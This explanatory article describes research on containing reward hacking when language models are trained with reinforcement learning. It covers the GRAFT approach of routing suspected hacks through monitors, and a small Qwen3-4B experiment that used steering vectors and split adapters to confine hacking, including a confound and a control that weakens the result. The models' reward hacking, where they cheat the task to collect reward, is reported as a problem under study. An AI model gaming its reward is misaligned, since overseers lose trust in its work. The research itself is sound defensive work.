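A developer with several monitors can use some for penalties and others for routing. A monitor that is hard to fool could safely affect the reward, while one suspected of missing some cases could control only which part of the model is updated. Ward and colleagues haven't tested GRAFT with a language model as the monitor, although developers would likely use one. All their reinforcement learning used tasks that required a single answer instead of a long sequence of actions.

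### Routing without labels

Even a weak monitor needs someone to specify what a hack looks like. In 2026, a researcher with a single graphics card tried to replace the monitor with a *steering vector*, a direction in the model's activations. The vector was the average difference between the activations for about 20 hacked solutions and 20 honest ones, all written for the purpose. Solutions that pointed in the hacking direction would update only a removable adapter. The experiment used Qwen3-4B and problems from the benchmark in *Steering RL Training*.

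Hacking fell from 32% to zero in the first results, but a vector for the difference between vampires and werewolves worked just as well. To save time, the researcher had added ready-made hacks to the early training batches. These differed from the model's own answers in ways unrelated to cheating, so almost any meaningful direction could tell them apart. On answers the model had produced itself, the vectors were poor classifiers. None scored above 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives extra weight to avoiding false alarms, while directions fitted to the true labels scored up to 0.69.

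The researcher then dropped the classifier and changed only the starting weights, setting one half of an adapter to point towards hacking and the other half away from it. Every answer could update both halves, but the researcher expected hacking to collect in the half that already pointed towards it. The trained model hacked at a rate of 0.529 with both halves on. Deleting the hacking half reduced this to 0.195, a drop of about 63%, and the remaining model solved about 17% of the problems honestly.

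A control experiment weakens this result. When the directions were reversed, so that the half meant for hacking was kept, the final hack rate was 0.22 and the model solved 15% of the problems. If the starting direction had determined where hacking was learned, the reversed model should have hacked far more. Much of the drop may therefore have come simply from deleting half of what the model had learned. The runs were short and the test sets small, so a larger experiment could still find a real effect of the starting weights.
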